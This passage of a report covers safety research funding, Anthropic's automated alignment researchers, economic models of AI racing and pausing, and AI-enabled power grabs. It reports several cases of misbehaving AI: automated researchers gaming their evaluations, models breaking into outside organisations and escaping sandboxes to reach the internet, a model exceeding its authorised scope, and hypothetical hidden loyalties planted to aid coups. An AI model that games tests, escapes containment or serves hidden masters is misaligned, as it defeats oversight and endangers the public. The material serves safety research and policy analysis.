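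The two studies found different gaps in companies' safety research. Companies wrote little about harm from products already in use, perhaps because an unfavourable finding could help someone suing them. They also wrote little about dangers that might appear only in much more advanced systems, and research on those dangers does nothing for current sales. Most of their work concerned the models they were about to sell.

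Delaney and colleagues' prediction about interactions between AI systems already looks too pessimistic. A study listed on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* found that teams of AI agents produced more effective but less aligned solutions than single agents. In 2026, Google DeepMind, Schmidt Sciences and others offered up to $10 million for research on these interactions. Companies now sell agents that work together, so they have a commercial reason to study how groups of them fail. Research on safety by design still depends more on public money. ARIA, a British research agency, includes teams working on mathematical verification of AI systems in its list of *Funded projects*.

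### Company money and access to models

OpenAI contributed about a fifth of the Alignment Project's money. According to Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*, OpenAI says its contribution doesn't influence which projects receive grants, and the AI Security Institute oversees the selection. This arrangement gives researchers more freedom than asking OpenAI for money directly would. A fund that hopes for another contribution may still prefer not to embarrass its donors, which also included Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business.

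OpenAI also argued that frontier developers are uniquely placed to do research that needs large amounts of compute and advanced models, while independent teams can explore ideas that don't fit a company's plans. It expected to support projects that drew on fields such as economics, cryptography and cognitive science. This division of labour makes sense for new ideas, but if outsiders do mostly theory, few people will be able to check developers' claims about their own models.

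The OpenAI Foundation has a more direct conflict of interest. It owns a large stake in OpenAI, and Zaremba, who leads its work on AI resilience, co-founded the company. OpenAI says the foundation will support independent testing of AI models, better industry standards and basic safety research. If a tester funded by the foundation found a serious flaw in an OpenAI model, the foundation's stake could therefore lose value. By 1 November 2026 the foundation had not published a list of its AI resilience grants, so outsiders couldn't check whether it had paid anyone to examine OpenAI.

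Even researchers without company funding may need data that only developers have, such as records of how people use their models, internal reports of safety incidents and fine-tuning data. Strauss and colleagues say that public access to a model often doesn't reveal details that matter for safety, and that academic partnerships typically require the company's approval before publication.

A right to block publication can distort the evidence even if the company rarely uses it. Suppose ten teams study a model and five find a serious problem. If the company blocks three of those five papers, the public sees seven papers, and only two (29 per cent) report a problem. Researchers who expect a dispute may also choose a less sensitive question.

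Free computing time can come with narrower conditions. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers researchers up to $50,000 in credits for safety work on open-weight models, which they can spend only on the company's training service, Tinker. Mercor, which gives researchers paid time with experts from its platform, offers $5 million in safety grants but excludes start-ups that sell AI training data. Such grants can still produce useful research, but the companies decide which tools researchers use and who can apply.

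Strauss and colleagues recommend giving outside researchers standardised access to data from models in use, and legally protecting companies from being punished for disclosing it. Drug, car and aircraft makers already face independent testing and mandatory disclosure. The data include people's private conversations, so an access scheme would have to protect users as well as companies. A public body could decide who qualifies for access, so that developers couldn't exclude their critics.

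### Relying on a few philanthropies

Philanthropic money avoids some of these conflicts, but it comes from very few funders. Manifund's estimates, taken as shares, give an effective number of funders of about 1.8 for 2025 and 3.0 for 2026. The true figures are probably lower, because the funders share donors. Moskovitz, for example, provides $29 million of the $63 million in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 main round. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund among the main supporters of FAR.AI, an independent laboratory. A research group that Coefficient Giving rejects therefore has few other funders to ask.

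Coefficient Giving also has to make these decisions with a small staff. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment post, predicts that a new employee will direct more than $30 million in the first year and perhaps more than $100 million. A typical grant needs approval from only one person besides the employee who investigated it, so researchers can start sooner. Coefficient Giving approved one $10 million grant 12 days after first discussing it, for an institute that will encourage leading mathematicians to work on AI safety. But if both the investigator and the approver dislike an approach, it may not get money anywhere.

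Philanthropies, like companies, can favour particular subjects. According to a second-hand figure in Longterm Wiki's *All Source Checks*, 68 per cent of the $28 million in technical safety grants that Open Philanthropy had recorded for 2024 went to testing and benchmarks. Companies were already doing much of that work, but independent testing has extra value because companies have reasons to make their own models look good.

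Funders may also care what grantees say in public. In October 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund withdrew a recommended grant because of a researcher's public statements, which it called objectionable and contrary to its values. The organisation that runs the fund doesn't want to recommend work that would foreseeably inflame public debate about AI. Donors are entitled to make such choices, but when there are so few of them, their choices can affect what researchers across the field feel free to say.

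Coefficient Giving acknowledges part of the problem in *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders*, which argues that new donors could support areas and organisations that its own main donor is not well placed to support. According to its *2025 Letter from the CEO*, Coefficient Giving directed more than $200 million from other donors across all its causes in 2025. But donors who give through Coefficient Giving can leave the choice of projects to the same staff, so more donors don't always mean more independent decisions.

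The Survival and Flourishing Fund has a better remedy for this. It gives about 40 people roughly $400,000 to $500,000 each, from which they can approve small grants on their own. An unusual project therefore needs approval from only one of them. The same is true of a harmful project, as in the unilateralist's curse, so this arrangement is better suited to small, reversible grants than to large ones.

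Some funders also have rules about money from the AI industry. The Astralis Foundation accepts nothing from major AI companies or their employees. Coefficient Giving gives away the shares it acquires by investing in AI companies, so that it won't profit when the policies it supports help those companies. Funders with rules like Astralis's will have to turn down more money if much of the next wave of donations comes from people who made their fortunes at AI companies.

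### Anthropic's automated researchers

AI systems may soon do much of this research themselves. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) described an experiment in which AI agents studied how a weak model can supervise the training of a stronger one, and they outperformed human researchers. A larger experiment followed in August. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, asked Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 to find training methods for ten known problems:

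- sycophancy, or agreeing with a user's false belief
- jailbreaks, which trick a model into helping with something harmful
- prompt injection, or obeying instructions hidden in a document
- power seeking
- deception
- hallucination
- social bias
- privacy violations
- reward hacking, or exploiting a flawed measure of success
- concealing uncertainty

For each problem, four AI agents first surveyed the research literature. Five automated researchers then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each proposed a method, described it in a short paper, trained a small open-weight model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and shared the score with the others before trying again. A separate copy of Claude checked the code before each run and rejected any method that used the test data or copied answers from a stronger model.

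The researchers scored each method by how much it closed the gap between the original model's test result and a perfect one. For example, a method that raised a result from 0.6 to 0.8 out of 1 closed half the gap. They combined the scores from three to five tests with a geometric mean, which falls to zero if any one test shows no improvement. They also disqualified methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

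The best methods closed between 26 and 96 per cent of the gap, depending on the problem. For all ten problems, the best method also improved the result on a test the automated researchers had never seen. Most of the methods chosen for further testing also made models safer in longer simulated conversations and still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

For comparison, 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety contributed 30 ideas on seven of the problems. Each had up to eight hours. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. Giving the automated researchers a human idea to start from made no difference.

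Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that on deception, the automated researchers closed an average of 85 per cent of the gap, while the human ideas closed an average of 20 per cent. These averages exaggerate how far behind the humans were, because Claude's best method was only 20 per cent better than the best human idea. The humans also had to submit their ideas without testing them, while the automated researchers could learn from about 150 attempts at each problem. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat the results as a direct comparison.

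Choosing the best of many attempts also exaggerates the result. If every method were equally good and random error had a standard deviation of 5 points, the best of 150 would score about 13 points too high. With four human ideas, roughly the number for each problem, the best would score about 5 points too high. The improvement on unseen tests shows that the automated methods had a real effect, but it doesn't show how much of their advantage over the human ideas was luck.

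As far as Anthropic could tell, cheating was uncommon. A monitor found it in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the AI systems resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a better score by chance. In others, they imitated the test format or disguised a forbidden plan. Chen and colleagues point out that these systems weren't trying hard to avoid detection, but future ones might.

In the most striking test, the weaker Claude Sonnet 5 spent 60 hours improving an early version of Opus 4.8, a near-commercial model. Using about 2,400 training examples, it closed 65 per cent of the safety gap, compared with 72 per cent for the version Anthropic released. But Sonnet 5 could repeatedly adjust its work to improve its score on the same audit that produced these figures, so the audit wasn't an independent check. It also covered only the ten chosen problems. The result therefore doesn't mean that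 a company could replace its normal safety training with 60 hours of automated work.

All of this research aimed to improve a clear score, and Chen and colleagues accept that their findings may not apply to problems without one. Nobody can measure a rare or newly discovered failure until someone builds a test for it. The researchers also didn't check whether the improvements would survive further large-scale training. Some failures may appear only after an AI system has worked for days, which would make each attempt much slower. Safety research could then fall behind capabilities research, where feedback is easier to get.

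In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) raise the more basic worry that much alignment research involves vague questions whose answers people can't reliably judge. Even without trying to deceive anyone, automated researchers could produce a convincing case that a new model is safe, with a serious mistake in it that neither people nor other AI systems notice. The August experiment avoided this difficulty by using problems that researchers already knew how to test.

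### Whether automation favours the largest developers

In the August experiment, an automated researcher cost about $4 an hour to run, so five of them working for 48 hours cost about $960. One person would earn $1,200 for eight hours at the $150 an hour Anthropic paid. About 150 half-hour training runs add 75 hours of chip time, which would cost at most $225 at $3 an hour. Anthropic also published the software, so a university group could repeat the experiment on one problem for less than $1,200.

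Cheaper research would also help in the public-good example. If the cost of research halved, developers would do four times as much, however many there were. One developer would still do 25 times as much as five, so automation wouldn't remove the incentive to leave the work to others.

Experiments on large models would be much harder to afford. Suppose a realistic test needs 1,000 chips for a day. At $2 per chip-hour, one attempt would cost $48,000 and 150 attempts would cost $7.2 million. The largest grant from the Alignment Project's first round was £1 million, and even public supercomputers could support few projects of this size. An organisation with a hundred times as much compute may still be short of good researchers when people do the research, but if AI systems do it, the organisation could run perhaps a hundred times as many experiments.

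Only Anthropic could have supplied the early version of Opus 4.8, and a developer may also keep its strongest model for its own researchers. If that model is much better at research than the public ones, outside groups will fall behind even if they can afford enough chips. Automation could therefore let more groups research small, well-understood problems while further concentrating the study of the newest models in the companies that make them.

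Philanthropies have begun to respond by paying for more compute. Coefficient Giving now encourages research groups to ask for larger computing budgets and higher salaries. The Foresight Institute offers grants, compute and office space in San Francisco and Berlin through its *AI for Science & Safety Nodes* because it fears that AI research is becoming too centralised. Researchers would still need a regulator or an agreement with the developer to get access to unreleased models.

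Independent checking also becomes harder if everyone depends on the same AI system. In the August experiment, Claude proposed the methods, approved the code and looked for cheating, so the same error could have affected all three jobs. The automated researchers' methods also tended to be similar. On sycophancy, 98 per cent of them used one published technique. An outside group can reduce this risk by using one company's model to check research done by another's, as long as the two models don't have the same faults. If there were only one frontier developer, the group would have to use that developer's model or a weaker open-weight one.

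## Slowing down: one developer's restraint compared with a common rule

Safety research takes time, whether people or AI systems do it. A developer can gain time by slowing its work on more capable models, but this can let more rivals get close to the frontier. Rivalry therefore shortens the time available for safety research.

### Why delay enlarges the field

Suppose a leading developer has two rivals one and two months behind it, and three more that are nine, ten and eleven months behind. If the leader pauses alone for six months, the two close rivals overtake it. If a common rule stops the top three for six months, nobody overtakes them, but the other three end up only three to five months behind the leader. The next and more dangerous stage then begins with six close competitors instead of three. Poorer developers may also join them, because the cost of reaching a given capability keeps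 falling.

Stopping the leaders may also slow the followers. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), Gan cites an estimate by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that the leading country is four to eight months ahead of its closest rival. But the group thinks that if the leader stopped, the rival would need about a year to catch up, presumably because the rival would have no newer models to learn from. If the three followers in the example moved at half speed, the six-month stop would leave them six, seven and eight months behind.

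Opponents of slowing down argue that even a small lead, once lost, might never be regained. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that falling months behind on AGI could be permanent, so any arms-control agreement would be very unstable. On this view, a slowdown lets whoever refuses to take part, who may also be the least careful, build the decisive system.

Supporters reply that the months gained are unusually valuable. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls current models an "almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well. He believes an extra year or two of alignment research before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Which side is right depends partly on how much a month of delay improves safety.

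### What another month costs a racing developer

Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, quantifies this trade-off in his model of prizes and shared hazard. The model covers the period between AI that can automate the software engineering in AI research and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer chooses how much of its compute to spend on making its models more capable. A fixed 5 per cent goes to safety research, and the rest is used to serve customers. Safety knowledge builds up over time and makes every later model less dangerous. A catastrophe caused by any developer destroys every developer's business.

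The hazard added up over the whole period is the cumulative hazard. A cumulative hazard of 1.39 gives a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. The value of a month, *V*, is how much the cumulative hazard falls if every developer takes one month longer. A racing developer accepts another month of delay only if

*V* ≥ *Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π

Here *N* is the number of developers and *r* is the monthly discount rate, which measures how much they prefer earlier profits. The contest sensitivity, κ, measures how much a head start improves a developer's odds of winning the prize for commercial leadership. The last term, π, is the prize's share of the industry's total value.

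For three developers, Gan sets *r* at 0.25 per cent, κ at 7.5 per cent a month and π at one half. The hurdle is then about 8.3 per cent, the sum of 0.25 for later profits, 0.5 for the hazard externality and 7.5 for the contest. Meeting it would mean lowering a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe to about 73 per cent. Under a common rule the hurdle is only 0.25 per cent, because nobody's odds of winning change when everyone arrives a month later.

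The contest matters so much because a developer that delays alone bears the whole loss. Its chance of winning the prize falls from 33.3 to about 31.7 per cent, which lowers the expected value of its business by 2.5 per cent. Receiving profits later lowers that value by another 0.25 per cent. The delay reduces only the developer's own third of the industry's hazard, so a month's delay must be worth three times 2.75 per cent, or 8.25 per cent, before the developer gains from it.

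| Scenario | Compute spent on capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two racing developers | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three racing developers | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five racing developers | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Three, with κ halved | 8% | 29 months | 49% |
| Three, with a prize that doesn't depend on speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
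| Three under a common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Three under a common rule, with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

The hurdle falls to 5.0 per cent with two developers instead of three, and rises to 10.6 per cent with four. In these cases each developer keeps its own compute, and the total hazard at a given research share does not depend on the number of developers. Halving κ, which makes the race less decisive, reduces the danger slightly more than removing a developer does.

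The common rule here is the one best for the developers' businesses. It leaves out the public's losses in a catastrophe, which would justify even more caution, and customers' benefits from getting better AI sooner, which would justify less.

### One developer alone

If one of the three developers cuts its research to 0.06 per cent of compute, the other two cut theirs only from 50 to 35 per cent. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 per cent, about a quarter of the reduction under the common rule. By Gan's formulas, the two rivals finish in about 20 months, four years before the restrained developer, whose chance of winning the prize drops to about 1 per cent.

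The same formulas show what each developer gains or loses. In the table, each business has an expected value of 100 when all three race.

| Situation | Chance of catastrophe | The developer that acts differently | Each of the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three race | 75% | 100 | 100 |
| One slows alone | 57% | 80 | 210 |
| All three follow the common rule | 6% | 330 | 330 |
| One breaks the rule by spending 5% on research | 19% | 570 | 170 |

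The restrained developer makes everyone safer but loses a fifth of its expected value, while the expected value of each rival more than doubles. All three would do much better under the common rule, but each would do even better by secretly breaking it. A voluntary promise to go slowly would therefore probably fail unless the others could detect and punish a breach.

Publishing every capability finding immediately would also remove the temptation, because no developer could get ahead. Each developer's research would raise the danger of the frontier they all shared, so each would take into account the full hazard it added. Gan finds that they would slow to the same average research share as under the common rule, 0.06 per cent.

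Real publication is slower and less complete. A company that publishes after three months keeps a three-month head start, and it can leave out its most valuable methods. Openness may then bring competitors closer together without ending the contest, as Bostrom warned in 2017. Gan's result also leaves out foreign developers, who could use the published findings without sharing their own.

### What drives the results

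The inputs are illustrative, not estimates. The 18 months and the 75 per cent come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, and Gan chose κ so that three racing developers would spend half their compute on research. The results therefore concern what changes when there are fewer developers, a weaker contest or a rule, and are not predictions of how fast three developers will race or how much danger they will face.

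Lower danger weakens the case for a common rule but doesn't remove it. When Gan refits the model to a 25 per cent chance of catastrophe, a common rule cuts that chance to 3.8 per cent, a fall of 21 percentage points, compared with 69 before the refit. The hurdle under racing drops from 33 times the hurdle under a common rule to about 7 times. The contest's share of the difference also falls, from 65 to 44 per cent, averaged over the two orders in which Gan removes the contest and the hazard externality.

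All of these results depend more heavily on the assumption that taking more time makes AI safer. If safety research achieved nothing, slowing down would increase the danger, because people would spend longer living with each hazardous model. Developers would then not slow down, whether they were racing or following a common rule. Gan also finds that better safety research makes developers race faster. If a month of research produced 25 per cent more safety knowledge, the risk would fall from 75 to 63 per cent at the old pace, but because developers would speed up, it would fall only to 66 per cent.

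The risk also depends on how long development takes. If full-speed development took nine months instead of 18, and the contest were otherwise the same, racing developers would spend 95 per cent of their compute on research and face a 77 per cent chance of catastrophe. A month of delay is worth less at that speed because it adds more dangerous exposure for each unit of progress.

The 69-month result also assumes that compute keeps doubling every six months. There would then be about 2,900 times as much compute at the end as at the start, so 0.06 per cent of the final amount would exceed the entire initial amount. Such a small share can finish the work only because of this growth. Growth at that rate for almost six years seems unlikely, especially if slower progress made new chips less profitable.

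Few governments would accept a delay of more than four years while a foreign rival carried on. With at most 12 months' delay, the common rule still leaves a 47 per cent chance of catastrophe, but that figure is based on safety research staying at 5 per cent of compute. In a companion paper, Gan considers a developer that first puts all its compute into safety and then follows the full-speed path a year late. By then compute has quadrupled, so an eighth of it is enough for the capability research that once needed half, and the rest can go to safety.

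In that scenario the chance of catastrophe falls to 8 per cent, even if safety research is only about 70 per cent as productive as Gan's main assumption. But customers would get no service for at least two years. A developer with compute bills as large as Anthropic's could hardly pay them without customers, so a company is unlikely to choose this plan unilaterally. The plan also fails if safety research is much less productive. If productivity is below 57 per cent of Gan's assumption, no plan could both limit the delay to 12 months and cap the hazard at close to 1 per cent a month.

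These figures also help to assess the objection that delay lets more developers enter the field. One of the scenario's assumptions is that a year's pause at the start reduces the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 40 per cent, so cumulative hazard falls from 1.39 to 0.51. If each developer added an equal hazard, the number of developers would have to grow from three to eight to cancel that benefit. If the pause reduced hazard by only a quarter, one newcomer would cancel the benefit. The objection is therefore strongest when safety research is slow or the newcomers are unusually careless.

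### When rivals hold back without a rule

Gan's developers choose one pace at the start and keep it, so they can't reward a rival's caution. *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, models two firms that watch each other and respond. Each can develop at any speed up to a maximum. A safety threshold, which represents progress in alignment and public preparation, rises at a fixed fraction *g* of that maximum speed. A disaster, which would end both firms' profits, is possible only when the more capable firm is above the threshold.

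A firm's own progress raises its profit at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers it at the smaller rate β. Suppose the hazard above the threshold is constant. Two cut-offs then determine what the firms do:

- Below (1 − *g*)(α − β), they race, and no equilibrium in which firms respond only to their current positions keeps both at the safe pace for good.
- Between (1 − *g*)(α − β) and (1 − *g*)α, racing and holding back are both equilibria.
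- Above (1 − *g*)α, racing at all times is no longer an equilibrium, but holding back is.

For example, suppose a year of full-speed development multiplies a firm's own profit by 2.7 (α = 1), a year of full-speed development by its rival divides that profit by 2.5 (β = 0.9), and safety advances at half the maximum speed. If both firms race, most of their gains cancel out, so both do better at the safe pace once the hazard exceeds 5 per cent a year. But if its rival always races, a firm that slows down gives up far more profit, so slowing down is worthwhile only if the hazard exceeds 50 per cent a year.

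Between 5 and 50 per cent, the outcome depends on what each firm expects of the other. Both would prefer to hold back, and they can do so if each expects the other to be cautious, but they will race if they expect a race. Faster safety research makes restraint easier because firms give up less profit by keeping to the safe pace. If safety advanced at 80 per cent of the maximum speed, the cut-offs would fall to 2 and 20 per cent.

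Restraint also has to begin early. If capabilities are already far above the safety threshold, safety takes so long to catch up that the leader prefers to keep its lead and accept the danger.

Hidden capabilities make restraint harder because a firm can cheat for longer before its rival responds. In the version with a delay between building a model and deploying it, each firm sees only the other's deployed models. Both keep to the safe pace until they see a breach, then race forever. In the example above, with profits discounted at 20 per cent a year and a hazard of 10 per cent, restraint fails if the delay is longer than about eight months. At a hazard of 8 per cent, it fails if the delay is longer than about five months.

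Fudenberg and Koh suggest that independent evaluators inside companies could shorten this delay by revealing progress before deployment. But in their model, both firms can see the safety threshold, whereas real developers disagree about how much capability is safe. A company could mistake a rival's honest disagreement for cheating and start racing. The model also has only two firms, so it doesn't show whether six could maintain the same restraint.

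*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay by a philosophy teacher, reaches a similar conclusion with simpler arithmetic. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does. Suppose winning with safe AI is worth *W*, a catastrophe is a loss of *D*, and stopping together is worth zero. A side that builds AI after its rival has stopped gains only if (1 − *q*)*W* exceeds *qD*, where *q* is the chance of catastrophe. If a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, that side does better to stop too when *q* exceeds 10 per cent.

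Above that point, the race becomes a stag hunt, a game in which each side wants to cooperate if it is confident that the other will. The cut-off doesn't depend on how bad it would be to lose the race, although Aschenbrenner's argument relies heavily on the fear of losing. That fear still matters if one side doubts that the other has stopped. Leaders also have to believe the danger is high. Two governments that each put it at 2 per cent would still be in a prisoner's dilemma at that ratio, even if the true figure were 30 per cent.

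In Gan's scenario, a developer gains by breaking the common rule even though racing is very dangerous. It can cheat moderately, which raises the chance of catastrophe only to 19 per cent, and it counts a catastrophe only as the loss of its own business. A developer that also cared about everyone else's losses would have less reason to cheat.

### Calls for a slower pace in 2026

In June 2026, Anthropic proposed that leading companies find a coordinated way to slow or temporarily pause development, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic urges industry coordination to allow for a 'pause' in AI development* (2026). The company compared such an agreement to treaties on intermediate-range nuclear missiles, and said the leading laboratories would have to take part and show that they had slowed. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t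 convinced* reports that the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa doubted this was a genuine call to slow down.

The attack by OpenAI's models on Hugging Face in July made the question more urgent. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Sam Altman said that the attack had forced OpenAI to pause its own training, and that developers might have to pace AI so that society could adapt. In an open letter, more than 1,200 employees of frontier companies asked the American government to help develop tools for pacing, because competition discouraged companies from slowing down alone.

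In September, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must improve their models more slowly. He had earlier dismissed a substantial slowdown as untenable. According to Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains why we must slow the pace*, he changed course because AI was becoming better at developing its successors and because the Hugging Face attack had shown severe misalignment.

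Amodei proposed three steps. Each frontier company would give independent evaluators permanent access to its work, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would then seek agreements with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed only to the first. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* argues that this step makes the other two easier, because rivals are more likely to hold back if they can see each other's hidden models.

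Pacing, in this sense, is milder than a pause. The AI safety commentator Daniel Eth, quoted by the blogger Zvi in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, compares a pause to braking a car, and pacing to not fitting it with a rocket engine. Under a successful agreement, progress could therefore still be at least as fast as in 2025.

Altman agreed that developers needed to pace frontier development and promised evaluators similar access. According to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, though Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety concerns, as ETV Bharat reported in September.

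President Trump refused to slow down, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". The Chinese newspaper *Global Times* described Amodei's plan as an attempt to curb China's AI development and preserve American dominance. It had some grounds for suspicion, because Amodei also wanted tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment going to China. Other critics warned that government intervention could mainly protect the profits of established companies. The voluntary White House Accord, which six companies signed that month, did not limit the speed of AI development.

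### What rivals did during the pauses

According to OpenAI's own account, *Path to Astra* (2026), its first pause lasted two weeks and covered training meant for its next products, while its largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August. Rivals kept releasing models that month, including xAI's Grok 4.6 on 12 August and a DeepSeek test model on 21 August. Anthropic was also holding back some work after discovering that its models had broken into outside organisations. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it said it had stopped outside cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. It released Claude Fable 5.1 the day after publishing that account.

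OpenAI paused training again in September, after a research model exploited a configuration error to reach the internet. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their test environments, and repaired the flaws they found. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that training resumed on 1 October, and The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the pause lasted 11 days.

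Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 two days into this pause, and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon the day before it ended. Both companies must have trained these models earlier, so the releases don't show whether either sped up to take advantage of it. No rival is known to have stopped training because OpenAI did.

Reuters reported in late September that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI instead released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, a week after Anthropic and Google released new flagship models, and it still ranked second on Artificial Analysis' index. Holding back a release sets a company back less than slowing development, because the company can keep building its next model in the meantime.

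These pauses are a weak test of the models. At the frontier's recent rate of progress, 11 days is worth about 0.4 points on Epoch AI's index, well within the margin of error. Each pause was also a response to the company's own accidents or test results. The pauses show that a leading developer can stop briefly without losing its place, but not that it could keep its place after stopping for the year or more that Amodei thinks would be useful.

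In *Coordinated pausing*, Alaga and Schuett had proposed that when a model failed a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer would pause related work, and other developers would learn of the result and pause too. Under this scheme, OpenAI's problem in September could also have stopped similar work at Anthropic and Google. Companies would have less to lose by reporting a failure, though each might also want the tests to be easy enough that nobody failed.

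In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) turned to principles for legislation and Anthropic's voluntary steps. He argued that the size of the risk depends on the choices of the people who build AI. He also described a benefit of acting alone that Gan's model leaves out. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies often become more interested in the practice.

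The blogger Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks this mechanism is real but objects that Anthropic has to race in order to set the example, and that its racing encourages others to race too. Recruitment probably spreads safety practices better than it slows development. A company can copy a rival's testing policy without losing much time, but copying its slower pace would mean giving up part of its lead. Some researchers would also rather work wherever models are improving fastest.

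## Control of powerful AI by a few people

The main argument against concentrated AI development is that a few executives or officials could use AI to rule everyone else, even if the transition to powerful AI involved no accidents. A common rule could give developers more time to make AI reliable, but reliable AI does what its controllers want. Better safety research doesn't remove this risk, because a would-be dictator also benefits from systems that follow instructions faithfully.

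### How a small group could seize power

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar consider how a head of state, a general or the head of an AI company could use AI to take over a country. They cover both armed coups and the gradual removal of limits on an elected leader. Both have usually required many willing helpers, and the three argue that AI could remove this requirement, even in established democracies.

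When President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law in December 2024, soldiers went to the parliament. Lawmakers still got inside and voted to lift martial law within three hours. A special forces commander later testified that he hadn't carried out an order to drag them out. If machines had replaced the soldiers, the result would have depended on whose orders the machines followed.

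Suppose a plot needs 20 commanders to obey, and each independently has a 90 per cent chance of doing so. The chance that all 20 obey is only 12 per cent. If AI systems that always obey replace 15 of them, the chance of full obedience rises to 59 per cent. Real officers watch one another, so refusals tend to spread, but this protection also weakens as AI replaces more of them.

Having several developers can restore some of the resistance to illegal orders if the army buys from all of them and each trains its systems to refuse such orders. A plotter would then have to disable several sets of safeguards. But the number of suppliers makes little difference if all the systems obey the same commander.

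An AI system could also appear to serve its owner while secretly serving someone else. A few insiders at a developer could train this secret loyalty into a model, which might behave normally in tests and act on the loyalty only when a coup began. If the model helped build its successors, it could pass the loyalty on to them without further human help.

With more suppliers, more people can plant a hidden loyalty, but each supplier's systems control less. Suppose each developer has an independent 5 per cent chance of selling compromised models, and a government buys equally from three. If a plotter needs systems from at least two suppliers, the chance that enough are compromised is 0.7 per cent, compared with 5 per cent for a government with one supplier. The real figure would be lower, because two loyalties planted separately would probably be to different people. If one supplier's systems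 are enough, perhaps because they run the army's communications, the chance rises to 14 per cent.

A rival's experts could also help search for hidden loyalties if they could examine the model and its training data. This protection weakens if developers use the same AI to write their software or train their models on outputs from one another's models, because one hidden loyalty might then spread to all their models.

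Davidson and colleagues also worry about capabilities that only a few people can use. A company may restrict its strongest model to selected users, as Anthropic did with Mythos, or keep it to itself. If AI became much better than people at planning, hacking and designing weapons, anyone with sole use of the best system might defeat a government's defences. A second developer close behind could supply the government and the public with nearly equal tools.

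The faster AI progresses, the closer a second developer must be to the leader to keep it in check. If the productivity of AI systems doubles every six months, a three-month lead makes the leader's systems about 1.4 times as productive as its rival's. If AI takes over AI research and the doubling time falls to one month, the same lead makes them eight times as productive. A second developer also offers little protection if it agrees to share power with the leader. If both keep their best systems for their own executives, they may restrain each other, but the public will have nothing comparable to defend itself with.

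### The incentives of a dominant project

Cotton-Barratt (2024), in *AI, centralization, and the One Ring*, compares a single successful AGI project to the ring in *The Lord of the Rings*, which gives its owner enormous power and corrupts even people who mean well. He deliberately presents only the case against such a project. He argues that gaining enough power to take over the world is wrong in itself, because everyone else abruptly loses their influence and lives at the owner's mercy, even if the owner is benevolent.

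He explains how power corrupts mostly through other people's reactions. Individuals and companies behave well partly because others reward them for it. Since it is difficult to hide selfish motives all the time, these rewards gradually change what they actually want. Someone with enough power no longer depends on anyone's approval. Subordinates stop reporting bad news, and each small abuse makes the next one easier to justify. The project would also attract people who want power for its own sake.

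Even a leader who intended to share power would have a reason to wait. Giving power away is hard to undo, and a leader who keeps it can still share it later, so the leader could keep postponing the handover. A dominant project also doesn't have to please customers to survive, so it could commit the world to one vision of the future without finding out whether other people wanted it.

Some people doubt that absolute power would make its holder worse. Past dictators feared rivals and listened to flatterers, whereas a completely secure ruler with a truthful AI adviser would have less reason to be cruel and would know more about the results of their decisions. But the ruler would still have to ask for the truth and act on it, and someone living in perfect comfort would be under little pressure to reconsider anything. The struggle to win such power may also favour ruthless people.

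Cotton-Barratt thinks even three projects would be considerably safer than one in this respect. They would have to compete for customers, which would put powerful AI in more hands, and customers could demand evidence that the models weren't secretly loyal to their developer. If one project abused its power, the others could punish it. But he warns that three is still very few, and that the projects could collude.

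### How competitors could lose control together

Competition limits the power of careful developers as well as reckless ones. The AI researcher Andrew Critch illustrated this danger in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) with stories in which people lose control of the world although no person or AI system planned it.

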